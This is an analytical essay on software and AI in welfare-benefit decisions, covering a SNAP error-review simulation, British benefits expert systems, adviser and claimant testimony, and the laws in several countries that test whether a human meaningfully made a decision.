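Some offices use a program only to decide where people should look for mistakes. This has mattered more to American states since a 2025 federal law gave them a financial reason to reduce errors in SNAP, the food-assistance programme. From October 2027, a state must pay at least 5 per cent of its benefit costs if its overpayments and underpayments together reach 6 per cent of the total. This could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

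One way to reduce payment errors is to have an experienced colleague check a caseworker's decision before any money goes out. No state has enough staff to check every decision, so states have to choose which cases to review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) used a simulation to compare two ways of choosing, separately and together. A statistical model can rank cases by their risk of error, as many states already do, but it does not identify what is wrong. A language model could read the documents and flag a specific discrepancy, such as wages that do not match a payslip.

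The simulation used 2024 data from the detailed reviews of SNAP cases that state auditors carry out under federal rules. Of the 48 mainland states and the District of Columbia, 27 started at or above the 6 per cent limit. Flags alone brought 19 of them below it, risk scores alone 25, and the combination 26. Where both risk scores and the combination succeeded, risk scores typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combination.

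These results come from a simulation in which no language model read any files, so they depend on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions. The simulated AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it could detect, and 80 per cent of its flags are correct. A reviewer spends five minutes on a flag and corrects a real error 80 per cent of the time. Without a flag, checking one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time.

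Much of the advantage follows from the assumed times and success rates. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags and correct about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). The same reviewer can make six ordinary checks, and only three would succeed even if every one were on a part of a case that contained errors. The simulation may also allow too much time for ordinary review. In one state's case study, staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, whereas the simulation allows 20. Chohlas-Wood varied the times, success rates and other assumptions one at a time, and the combination remained cheaper in most of the states where both methods reached the target, which makes the direction of the result more convincing than the figure of seven.

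The design has a lot in its favour as a way of dividing work between people and software. The caseworker decides first. The program then flags a specific possible error, which a second person can check against a document. If the error is real, the case goes back to the original caseworker to correct. Bench-Capon and colleagues sketched the same arrangement for benefits clerks in the 1980s, but without the independent reviewer.

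The simulation uses more optimistic assumptions about reviewers. One flag in five is false, and reviewing a false flag takes five minutes but never leads to a wrong correction. The Los Angeles caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions, so some real reviewers would probably accept false flags. Of every 100 flags, 80 would be real, and reviewers would correct 64 errors. If they also accepted half of the 20 false flags, they would introduce 10 new errors, some of which could reduce a family's food assistance. In the simulated combination, reviewers also check only the flagged points in a flagged case, so they would miss an unreported job if the program had flagged only the rent.

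The calculation leaves out people who were wrongly refused, because it uses state auditors' reviews that cover only households that received benefits. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the simulation does not establish whether such tools would reduce wrongful refusals, and recommends that trials measure access to benefits as well as payment errors. States could run the same program on proposed refusals to look for income that a caseworker had counted twice or a deduction they had missed. But the new penalty depends on errors in the benefits that states pay, so a state that considered only its own budget would have little reason to check refusals.

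## What advisers and claimants say about these systems

Advisers and claimants can describe problems that auditors seldom learn about from counting wrong decisions, such as an adviser misreading a question on the screen or a claimant giving up after an hour on hold. One clear example may be enough to show that a fault exists, but not how common it is or whether the advice was right. Officers in Colorado praised a tool that did not improve most of their work, so the satisfaction scores for Caddy and Nava's chatbot should also be read with caution.

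### Three programs on a social worker's desk

In *Welfare Benefits Packages*, Rafferty, Smith and Glastonbury (1989) tested the three most widely used British benefits programs for the journal *New Technology in the Human Services*. Smith was a practising social worker, but Rafferty and Glastonbury had not given benefits advice for some time. The first program, Maximiser, came from Ferret, a company founded by former Citizens Advice staff. The second, Welfare Benefits Adviser, was sold by the computer manufacturer ICL to offices whose staff had no benefits training. The third was free and came from the Lisson Grove Health Centre in London, where a GP had found that some chronically ill patients were not getting the benefits they were entitled to.

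They timed each program on the case of Clare, a disabled single parent with two disabled children.

| Program | Time | Screens | What the reviewers valued | What they distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 12 minutes | 37 | Detailed help, with some case law | No sign on screen that a question used a legal term |
| Welfare Benefits Adviser | 8 minutes | 31 | Plain English and reasons for each question | Too few questions about rent |
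| Lisson Grove | 14 minutes | 81 | A printout of every question and answer | Used a wrong child benefit figure after warning about it |

As far as the reviewers could tell, all three programs gave accurate results on three test cases, but the questions were difficult to answer. The reviewers entered mobility and attendance allowances under "Other Income" in Maximiser, then learned from a help screen that they should have left them out. Lisson Grove's program first used "disabled" in its everyday sense and later to mean eligible for a disability benefit. ICL's program asked "Are you married? (Or living with someone)" and accepted only yes or no, which is awkward for a single parent who has separated but not divorced.

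The 1989 working party had warned that users might give a term a different meaning from the one used in the program, and here people who knew the field did so. An adviser had to know which ordinary words had legal meanings and when to open the help screen. With Maximiser, the adviser also had to know that either member of a couple could claim, and that the choice of claimant could affect a disability payment. The reviewers concluded that the programs could not fully replace a thorough grounding in benefits, but they still wanted a program in every front-line office.

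They also saw the programs as a way to challenge the department's calculations. Lisson Grove's printout was the most useful for this, because an adviser could use it to show an official the answers behind a claim. Three test cases are too few to establish how accurate a program is, and Smith already used Lisson Grove's program at work. But the badly worded questions are convincing evidence even without a larger sample.

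### Reading the rules or running the program

In *Knowledge Base as a Preferred Alternative to an Expert System*, Manning (1992) wanted social workers to have something closer to an electronic book. Menus would lead to pages on the law, local procedures and ways of handling a problem, and the social worker would decide what applied. Manning objected that an expert system takes its user through a fixed sequence to a conclusion, which some workers would accept without question and others would be unable to explain. Manning also said that nobody had settled who was responsible if a worker or client wanted to do something else.

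Manning's main example was a Dutch experiment with a benefits expert system. People who used it got the best result by legal standards but the lowest benefits. People who consulted a social worker got more, because the social worker considered their circumstances and made choices in their favour. This is a good argument for human advice if the law allowed those choices, but if it didn't, some clients may later have had to repay the money. Manning does not say whether the law allowed them, and he gives no figures. His own project supplied programs of the kind he recommended.

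In the summer of 1990, Hayes and Acton randomly assigned 43 social work students to learn and calculate benefits with either Maximiser or printed handbooks (*New Technology in the Human Services*, 1991). On the test cases, 20 of the 22 Maximiser users scored in the upper half of the range, compared with one of the 21 handbook users. Previous teaching made no difference. When the students later answered questions from memory, 71 per cent of the handbook group scored in the upper half, compared with 33 per cent of the Maximiser group.

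Manning was probably right that people learn more by reading the rules, but reading them was a very poor way to work out a client's benefit. A program that calculates the benefit and shows the relevant rule would meet both needs better than an electronic book alone. The students' opinions also suggest that testimony should be treated with caution, because those who had used Maximiser all day made more complaints about it than those who tried it after a day with the handbooks, one of whom called it "much quicker".

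Ravetz and Quaid (1992) defended the opposite approach in *An Expert System to Advise on Sexual and Marital Discrimination at Work*, published in the same issue as Manning's article. Their program presented yes-or-no questions, explained them with examples and showed the reasoning behind its recommendation. They deliberately biased it towards finding discrimination, and told advisers who did not know the law to use it to prepare for a conversation with someone who did. Designers could similarly bias a benefits program towards finding entitlement, so that its mistakes led more often to an unnecessary consultation than to a lost claim.

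### Half an hour at the computer

In the early 1980s the social security department put computers in some local offices for claimants to use unaided. Joyce Epstein studied 398 people who tried them, and Rafferty and colleagues report that most preferred the computer's calculation to one by an officer or other professional. Nearly all the staff complained that a session took half an hour when they could answer a simple question at once, but hardly any claimants minded. More than a quarter of those surveyed had come about something specific and learned that they might qualify for a different benefit.

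Staff wanted to answer the question and see the next person, while claimants were content to spend longer if a person or a computer considered their whole situation. Epstein attributed this to people disliking the wait for attention rather than the attention itself. The sample consisted of people who had tried the computer, so it may have included few who found it daunting.

Gareth Morgan, whose firm made Maximiser, used Epstein's findings in Morgan and van Oorschot (1996), *Do welfare benefit calculation systems reduce non-take up?* The journal's editors had asked the two men to argue opposite sides. Morgan argued that a program can show people benefits they have never heard of, catch wrong payments and include the questions an officer forgets. He also argued that telling people the specific sum they could get encourages them to claim it.

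Wim van Oorschot, a social security researcher at Tilburg University, replied that calculating entitlement is only one small step in getting a benefit. On average, 30 to 40 per cent of people entitled to means-tested benefits did not receive them, whereas people rarely missed out on benefits without a means test. He blamed complicated rules, officials' discretion and the stigma of claiming. A calculator could handle the complicated rules, but many people never looked for information or decided whether to claim, and most offices waited for them to come in. After about twenty years of such programs, he knew of no country where they had seriously reduced the number of people missing out.

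Morgan and van Oorschot were much closer in their second pieces. Morgan agreed that a calculator could not fix a benefits system, and van Oorschot agreed that it would help the people who used it. Suppose 35 of every 100 entitled people are not claiming, and only five of those 35 meet an adviser. An adviser with a perfect calculator could help all five, as Morgan expected, but the other 30 would still go without, as van Oorschot expected. Advice agencies can reach a few more by checking the benefits of clients who come about something else, which Morgan said was already common practice.

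Van Oorschot thought computers might make a substantial difference once they were as much a part of daily life as television.

### Advice without an adviser

By 2005 the Legal Services Commission, which ran legal aid in England and Wales, wanted an expert system that would advise the public directly on debt and benefits online. In *electronic advice*, Treloar (2005) raised the plan on Rightsnet, a website for welfare rights workers, where five people argued about it.

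Treloar, a policy officer for London advice services, described a client facing eviction for rent arrears, which had built up because housing benefit was late after post was lost. A client using the program alone might ask only about the eviction. Morgan answered that the adviser's questions could be written as rules, such as asking why the person faces eviction and, if there are arrears, asking about housing benefit. Such rules work only for problems somebody has foreseen. A housing association adviser who used and liked one of Ferret's calculators objected that the harder task is making sure the client understands. This adviser had spent years trying to explain one housing benefit deduction simply and still found it difficult.

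Morgan thought a decent system could serve at least 80 per cent of the population. A law centre adviser replied that the rest might be the people who most needed protection. Much of the dispute was about what claimants would have without the program. Treloar and the two advisers compared it with a good adviser, while Morgan compared it with no advice at all, because in parts of Wales the nearest advice agency was two hours away by public transport. He put the budget at about £250,000, enough for roughly six advisers.

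Morgan's comparison seems right for someone who cannot reach an adviser. It does not address the advisers' fear that the government would pay for the program by cutting their services, which would leave clients who could not use it with nobody to help them. All five had professional interests in the outcome, and no claimant took part.

Many people now consult a program without waiting for an official one. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,287 people in the UK, of whom 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those, 233 had discussed the dispute with an AI chatbot, without an adviser to check the answer. The other five in six had not used one, so van Oorschot's passive claimants have not disappeared.

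### Ten applicants who had been turned down

In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Americans who had dealt with SNAP, the food-assistance programme, and had been rejected at least once. Each tried a GPT-4o-based assistant that used a state policy manual.

Several claimants liked the idea of asking questions without feeling watched or taking up someone's time. One looked forward to not spending an hour on hold. Another accused a caseworker of lying in their file about tens of thousands of dollars in income, and expected an AI to be neutral, but still preferred to get information from caseworkers for their experience and foresight. A third found it more meaningful to take an application to someone who would listen than to send it online for officials to judge "according to the parameters".

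The applicants also wanted different things from caseworkers' discretion. One wanted a single standard for money from a relative, because caseworkers might treat it as either a loan or income. Joan might agree, but not if the standard counted her aunt's £1,800 as hers. Another applicant remembered a caseworker who had suggested other proof of housing costs when he had no lease. Claimants can reasonably want both consistency and help with an unusual case. The Australian veterans' program, which required checks before any refusal, offered some of both.

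Five of the ten participants accepted the assistant's answers without further checking. Others wanted to ring the office or see the regulation. The researchers had warned everyone that the assistant could be wrong, so a warning on the screen will probably not be enough for many claimants.

These ten were not typical applicants. Jo and colleagues recruited them on Reddit. Nine had degrees, and they rated their own digital skills highly. They used the assistant only briefly, and some talked about it as if it would decide claims, although it only gave information. Their accounts are better evidence of the problems they had experienced with caseworkers than of how they would use a chatbot over months.

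### Less paperwork and more checking

British advice services are under pressure to save time. AdviceUK, a network of independent advice organisations, surveyed nearly 200 members. Three-quarters named rising demand as a key cause of pressure, and nearly half had reduced services in the past year. *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector* (2026), from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), records a discussion among people who run or support such services. CPAG also publishes the handbooks that Hayes and Acton's students used.

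Baljit Badesha, director of Nucleus Legal Advice, described 18 months of using Wyser Assist, which transcribes interviews and drafts case notes. Telephone volunteers could suddenly take many more calls. Badesha worried that this might exhaust them, so the service changed what it asked of them. Advisers could also spend more of each interview looking at the client instead of writing. Some clients did not want to be recorded, so staff turned the tool off for them.

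Clients' own use of AI sometimes made more work for advisers, even though clients may have felt better prepared. Some had already chosen a debt relief order, a legal way to clear debts, and the adviser had to ask questions the chatbot hadn't, such as how the order would affect their tenancy. Others sent long, polished emails that took time to sort out.

The sharpest conflict is over who checks the answers. Some advisers in the Caddy pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers without a supervisor, but members of the public want more assurance. In *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, the Legal Services Board reports a survey of 1,000 adults in England and Wales, who insisted on a minimum guarantee of accuracy and some human oversight at all times. Somebody facing a two-week wait for an appointment might accept less. But skipping a check saves the adviser a few minutes,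 while the client suffers most of the harm if the answer is wrong.

Badesha's service requires an adviser to edit and sign off every note. Badesha admitted that this puts the pressure back on the adviser, but saw no other option. This review gives clients some of the oversight they want, but takes up part of the time the tool was meant to save.

### Loss of skill

Direct testimony about deskilling is thin. Many people fear it, but hardly anyone describes having lost a skill by using one of these systems.

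Lindsey Poole, director of the Advice Services Alliance, raised the most specific concern in the discussion that CPAG recorded. An adviser who writes up an interview goes back over the advice and may notice a question they forgot to ask. If software writes the notes, the adviser may miss that chance, and a supervisor reading a polished summary may not see that the adviser needs training. Poole expected such tools to help beginners but worried about their effect on the most skilled advisers, having seen a new process in the probation service turn good practitioners into ordinary ones. That evidence is first-hand, but it comes from another service and a different kind of change.

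Dalibor Warburton of AdviceUK pointed out that advisers' notes can also make an interview look better than it was, whereas a transcript may show a supervisor what happened. Both effects are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on whether anybody reads the transcripts.

In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), American support workers and the people they help warned that automating paperwork and the search for services could erode workers' confidence and judgement. They were mostly describing what might happen. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) is equally tentative about the danger to caseworkers, which it introduces with "we can imagine".

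Hayes and Acton's memory test is firmer evidence, but it shows that students failed to learn rules in a day, not that experienced advisers forget them over years. Relying on remembered rules also has risks. Morgan cites a 1987 study in which experienced people working from leaflets did worse than beginners, in at least a few cases because they relied on outdated ideas and did not read the leaflets closely. An adviser who forgets the capital limit can look it up, but a memory test will not show whether an adviser has stopped routinely asking whose money is in the account. A supervisor would have to listen to the interview to find that out.

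## What law and public inquiries require of the responsible person

A judge who hears Joan's appeal must work out from the file alone who refused her and why. Most legal tests of whether a person made a decision depend on who had the power to make it, which is easy to establish. Fewer depend on what that person did, and only those can detect whether an expert system has replaced the person's judgement in practice.

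### Discretion and the mental process

In November 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government on administrative law, published *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*. The report set out 27 principles for departments that used expert systems. Under the most important ones, a system could make a decision only where the law left no discretion, and Parliament should authorise its use for those decisions. Discretion here means the legal freedom to choose between outcomes. Where an officer had discretion, a system could assist but should not recommend an outcome or guide the officer towards one.

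The ban on recommendations is stricter than most later law. It would rule out a screen that showed "refuse" to an officer with a discretion, even if the officer could ignore it. The Council did not require proof that officers obey such screens, because officials must not "fetter" a discretion, for instance by following a fixed policy when Parliament meant them to consider each case.

But the ban would probably not have helped Joan. Whether her aunt's £1,800 belongs to Joan is a question of fact and property law, and an officer who decides that it does cannot pay her out of sympathy. A department could call the capital rule non-discretionary and automate the whole refusal, including the decision about who owns the money, which needs the most judgement.

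In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered what counts as a decision. A computer-generated letter appeared to tell a taxpayer that a lump sum would clear his debt. He paid it, but the tax office then asked for more interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. Requiring human thought can therefore hurt people who rely on a computer's output, even though it can also help people challenge that output.

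The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021) examined how Revenue NSW automated orders requiring banks to take unpaid fines from people's accounts. The law left officials to decide whether to issue an order, but a program selected the accounts and issued the orders, which rose from under 7,000 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. Some people on benefits found their accounts empty. The agency later protected a minimum balance and added an official to authorise the orders, but the Ombudsman warned that adding a person to an automated process does not by itself make it lawful.

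At 1.6 million orders a year, an official who approved each working day's orders as one batch would approve about 6,400 at once, too many to consider individually. Spending one minute on each order would take about 16 full-time staff. An agency collecting so many debts could afford that, though a minute may not be long enough to discover that someone needs the money in their account for rent.

In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, the scheme that calculated debts from averaged income, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Attorney-General's Department then consulted on the framework in *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The 2004 principles are still mainly advice, set out in a guide whose latest edition is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025).

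### Hearings before an official who trusts the program

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process generally entitles people to notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes away their benefits. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that a hearing gives little protection if the hearing officer trusts the program that made the mistake. People tend to defer to software, so its suggestion can become the final decision. Citron's main example was Colorado, where programmers had in effect changed the law without telling anyone by putting more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Those rules led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

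Citron wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to learn that software makes mistakes. Officers would also have to explain in detail how far they had relied on the program. This requirement could reveal when officers had let the program's judgement replace their own. An officer who had to write "I used the program's capital total and did not ask whose money it was" would probably ask. The requirement would fail if the program drafted the explanation, since the Dutch officials in Groothuis's sample left faulty drafts uncorrected.

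Citron also changed the usual argument about cost. American courts weigh what an extra safeguard would cost the government against what a claimant stands to lose and how much the safeguard would reduce the risk of error. Paying an expert $50,000 to examine a program would be hard to justify in a dispute over $2,000. But if the same faulty rule has cost 1,000 people $2,000 each, $2 million is at stake and the examination costs $50 a person. The argument is strong for errors in a shared rule but weaker in Joan's case, because the program's rule may be right and the mistake may lie in how one officer described one payment.

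A federal rule for SNAP, the food-assistance programme, requires state employees to interview applicants and certify that they are eligible. These employees must be hired under a merit system, which is meant to keep political favouritism out of recruitment. Volunteers and other outsiders may not do this work, so the Los Angeles nonprofit caseworkers could not have approved a claim however well they knew the rules. The rule keeps a public employee answerable for each decision, but an employee can comply with it while accepting every result on the screen.

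Indiana's experience shows the limits of requiring state employees to make the final decision. From 2007, contractors led by IBM handled much of the state's benefits paperwork, while state employees still decided each case. Applicants with a missing document could be refused for "failure to cooperate" in a notice that did not name the document, so they could not tell what they needed to put right. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), Indiana's supreme court held that these notices violated due process.

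### When a score counts as the decision

European law comes closest to setting a test for what people do with a system's output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Read literally, the word "solely" would let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision without reviewing it.

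In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a low score. SCHUFA said that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA would have owed no explanation and the lender might not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

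The judges looked at how lenders acted on the scores and found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". On that reasoning, a benefits program could count as the decision-maker even if an officer signed every letter. Counsellors in the Polish job centres, who changed fewer than one result in 100, would have had trouble showing that they made the decisions themselves.

The test is still rough. The court set no figure for "strongly", and according to Verfassungsblog (2023) it took its description of lenders' behaviour from the German court that had referred the case. Relying heavily on a program that is nearly always right also doesn't prove bad judgement.

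An Austrian case shows how courts apply the idea to a public service. The employment service had developed a program that grouped jobseekers by high, medium or low prospects, which affected the help they could get. It planned to make advisers use the program from January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it. The authority feared that advisers with shorter interviews would routinely adopt the score. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, records a lower court's response that how staff might use the program was a separate question from whether the data processing was lawful. The higher court overturned that court's decision two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment.

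In September 2025 the lower court again found for the employment service, this time after examining the advisers' role in detail. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, advisers had to interview each person before judging their prospects. They were trained in what the program left out, such as debt and motivation, and could correct its result without the program later undoing the correction. The service also monitored their changes so it could step in if they accepted results routinely.

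These are good safeguards, and they cover most of the practical tests for substitution. But compulsory use never began, so the court was largely predicting how advisers would behave under pressure when it saw "no indications" that they would treat the score as decisive. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the service had to delete the data, so the tool will not be used again and the court's prediction will not be tested. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nonetheless describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use.

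### Oversight as a duty on designers

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations build and run systems, rather than how officials reach individual decisions. Its high-risk uses include assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 14, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

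No benefits office has to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

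It is also uncertain how many expert systems the Act covers. The 2026 amendments list "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types that official assessors may be approved to check. But the Act's introduction excludes programs that only carry out operations under rules written by people, which might describe a simple benefits calculator. A separate exemption covers some systems that only improve work a person has already finished, provided they do not profile people. A program that criticises an officer's completed draft might therefore face lighter regulation than one that recommends a refusal, which seems appropriate.

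Neither article sets a minimum time for each case. An office could train its staff well, give them full authority and then allow them 40 seconds a claim. A regulator that objected would have to argue that "support" includes enough time.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

British law does not require a person to decide a benefit claim. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a minister's decisions on benefits to be made by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Being responsible for a computer's operation is very different from being responsible for a judgement, and the officer may never see the claimant's name.

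Data protection law adds some safeguards. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Such decisions used to need a special justification, but most now need only an ordinary legal basis. The strict limits apply mainly where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

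Before the change, organisations had an incentive to involve a person before making a decision, because doing so avoided the restrictions. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, argues that this incentive has now gone for decisions without sensitive data. A council might involve a person only when a claimant objects. That would suit a confident claimant with a clear case, but not one who believes the refusal and so doesn't challenge it.

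The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has proposed a demanding reading of "meaningful" in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person would have to review the relevant facts, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. They must do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some decisions with no human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the person did. Somebody who only enters data for the system to decide on would not count, which would exclude an officer who typed "2,700" into a box and posted the resulting letter without reviewing it.

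The ICO had gone further in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). It said that reviewers should be confident they would not be penalised for overriding a system, and that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had made a genuine assessment. Routine agreement alone would not make the decisions solely automated, which answers the objection about a program that is nearly always right.

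But the draft guidance may also leave a gap for expert systems. It suggests that a system is not making its own decision when it simply applies a rule that people have already set, such as a business's rule that it accepts only certain payment cards. Read literally, this might put a program that enforces a £2,500 capital limit outside the safeguards. The ICO does list refusing a benefit as a decision with legal effect, but its detailed welfare example involves profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate somebody. The final guidance should make clear whether the safeguards cover programs that enforce such limits. A program that treats everything in Joan's account as hers does more than apply the limit, because that assumption is not in the rule.

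The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026. The ICO says its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will inform a statutory code of practice. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations on whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power either to rule out or to approve token checks.

Organisations may not recognise when software has replaced their staff's judgement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software and found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, often without realising it. A test that relies on organisations to classify themselves will miss those that are mistaken about how their staff work.

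### The person left to take the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes the danger of requiring a human in an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system's reputation. One example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel went out when the controls signalled a valve to close, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it was stuck open. Joan's officer could be similarly misled by a screen that shows £2,700 in Joan's account but not whose money it is.

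In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable, so that an agency adopts one it would otherwise have had to reject. Green proposed that agencies be required to show in advance that a system is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to submit that case to public review.

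The experiments in which people followed wrong advice support the first part of Green's argument. The second part is harder to test, but the Austrian judgment gives some reason for concern because it relied so heavily on written guidelines and training before compulsory use had begun. Neither part shows that removing the officer would help Joan, who would lose a check that is unreliable but is the only one she has unless she appeals.

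One reply is to make officers record their reasons. A later auditor can then see whether anyone considered the headstone, provided the officer wrote the reasons rather than the program. Records also help find faulty data. *Computer says no* (2017), a legal article, quotes the Australian judge Garry Downes on the danger that somebody enters the wrong data, or enters the right data wrongly, with no paper record to check against. In Joan's case, the figure of £2,700 is correct, but it is a mistake to count all of it as her capital. Only a record of why the officer counted the money would reveal that mistake.

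Another reply is to give officers the power to override the system and then check that they use it. An office that wants to protect claimants should count changes from refusal to payment separately from changes from payment to refusal, because the total number of overrides doesn't show how often officers overturn a refusal. Suppose a program recommends paying 900 claims and refusing 100, and officers change 20 of these recommendations. The override rate is 2 per cent, but if 19 of the changes turn a payment into a refusal, officers have overturned only one of the 100 recommended refusals.

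David Engstrom and Daniel Ho proposed prospective benchmarking in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020). Staff decide a random sample of cases without the program, for comparison with the rest. This doesn't require anyone to be able to read the software, and it can reveal deference to the program that no individual officer would notice or admit.

Suppose an office handles 50,000 claims a year and has officers decide a random 1,000 without the program. They refuse 15 per cent of these, while officers using the program refuse 20 per cent of the rest. The margin of error on the smaller group is about 2 percentage points, so the program is probably changing decisions, though the comparison doesn't show whether it is improving them.

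A general benchmark could also miss Joan's problem. If one claim in 500 involves money held for somebody else, the 1,000 hand-decided claims will include about two, so the office would do better to take extra cases from claimants whose savings are just above the limit. Staff must also still be able to decide claims unaided, though the benchmark would give them regular practice. The benchmark is the best of these replies because it measures what the officer adds, but none of the laws described here requires it.

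### Who answers for Joan's refusal

Suppose the program displays "refuse, capital over limit". Joan's note about the headstone is in the file and the officer has the authority to pay her, but the officer confirms the refusal after 40 seconds and records no reasons. Over the past year, officers in this office have reversed three of the program's 900 recommended refusals. The table applies each test to these invented facts, as if the relevant law covered her claim.

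| Test | What matters most | Joan's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Australian principles, 2004 | Whether the law gives the officer a discretion | Probably acceptable, because the capital rule gives none |
| Social Security Act 1998 | Whether an officer is responsible for the computer | Valid even if nobody had looked at it |
| SNAP staffing rule | Whether a merit-system employee decided | Acceptable if the officer is one |
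| Citron's proposals | Whether the officer explained their reliance on the program | Unacceptable |
| SCHUFA | Whether refusals nearly always follow the output | Probably an automated decision |
| ICO's draft guidance | Whether a person really assessed this claim | Probably an automated decision, unless the exception for fixed rules applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the design allows effective oversight | Could comply, once the rule applies |

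The tests that look at conduct detect the problem, while those that look at job titles, legal powers or design mostly do not. In Britain, though, Joan's main gain from detecting it would be information about how the department had reached its decision. If the refusal counts as solely automated, she can ask for a person to look at it and can contest it. But she could already ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which can decide for itself whose money it was.

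The officer is unlikely to be personally liable to her. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, from the late 1980s, the Court of Appeal held that an officer who decided benefit claims owed claimants no duty of care in negligence, because the proper remedy for a wrong refusal was an appeal. The officer may still have to answer to a manager or a disciplinary panel. Disciplining them would be fair if they had plenty of time to read the note and ignored it, but much less fair if 40 seconds was the office's target.

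The department is legally responsible for the decision, because its officers act for the minister and its computers are used on the minister's behalf. It must correct the refusal and pay any arrears. If it has broken data protection law and Joan has suffered damage as a result, she may also be entitled to compensation. Hiring a supplier does not change this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* tells Australian agencies that using an outside provider does not relieve them of the risks. The principle makes sense anywhere, since a claimant cannot choose or inspect the supplier.

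Suppliers usually answer to the department through their contract. In 2017 a judge ordered IBM to pay $78 million in its dispute with Indiana, but the award went to the state rather than to the families who had lost benefits. Shoosmiths explains that a claimant may have a direct claim against a supplier that breaks its own data protection duties. The SCHUFA judgment could also help against a company that independently produces a score. Updated EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data. They would not help Joan even in an EU country, because she has lost income. Six months at £17.70 a week comes to about £460, which would cover very little legal work.

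Wrong advice raises a different question, because an adviser does not make the decision. If an adviser told Joan not to bother claiming a benefit, and she lost money by relying on that, her legal claim would normally be against the advice charity, and she would have to show that it had failed to take reasonable care. A court would have to decide on the facts of the case whether an adviser can reasonably rely on an assistant like Caddy without opening its sources. A supervisor's approval would help the adviser's case, but it would also mean that two people at the charity had missed the mistake.

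An organisation that lets the public use a chatbot directly has no adviser to share the blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that they could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It also saw no reason why the passenger should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. This small-claims ruling does not bind British courts. A government chatbot that tells users to double-check its answers would also have a better defence than Air Canada did, but the warning would protect Joan less reliably than the department, because she may not know what to check.
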